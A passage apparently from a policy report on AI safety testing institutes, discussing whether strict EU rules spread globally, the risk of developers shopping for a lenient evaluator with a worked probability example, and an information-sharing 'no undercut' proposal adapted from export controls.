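Whether one country's strict rules help everyone else depends on what the rules require. Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views. One is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the extra documents that European law demands, so strict rules about paperwork don't spread. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and making a different model for each market would cost too much, so the European standard becomes the global one. Both could be true of testing, because a longer report mainly helps the country that demands it, while a fix that a developer makes to the model after one country's tests helps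 every user.

Developers might also look for the most lenient tester. They have little reason to at present, since institutes don't issue approvals, and there is no documented case of a developer doing so. They would have more reason if governments required AI systems to pass a test before sale and let developers choose the institute.

In the invented example, three independent institutes would all miss the danger only 2.7% of the time. But if the developer can try each in turn and needs a pass from only one, the dangerous model gets through 66% of the time. With the shared tool, that falls to 46%, because the institutes disagree less often. Shared methods therefore make it harder to shop for a lenient tester, but more likely that every institute misses the same danger.

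AI institutes could make it harder for developers to seek out a lenient evaluator by adapting a practice from export controls. Trager and colleagues describe a "no undercut" policy, under which countries that control sensitive exports share information so that a buyer can't easily shop around for a willing seller. Institutes could similarly tell each other whenever a developer submits a model, and share their findings even if the developer withdraws before testing ends. A developer could still go to a lenient institute, but that institute would know what a stricter one had already found.
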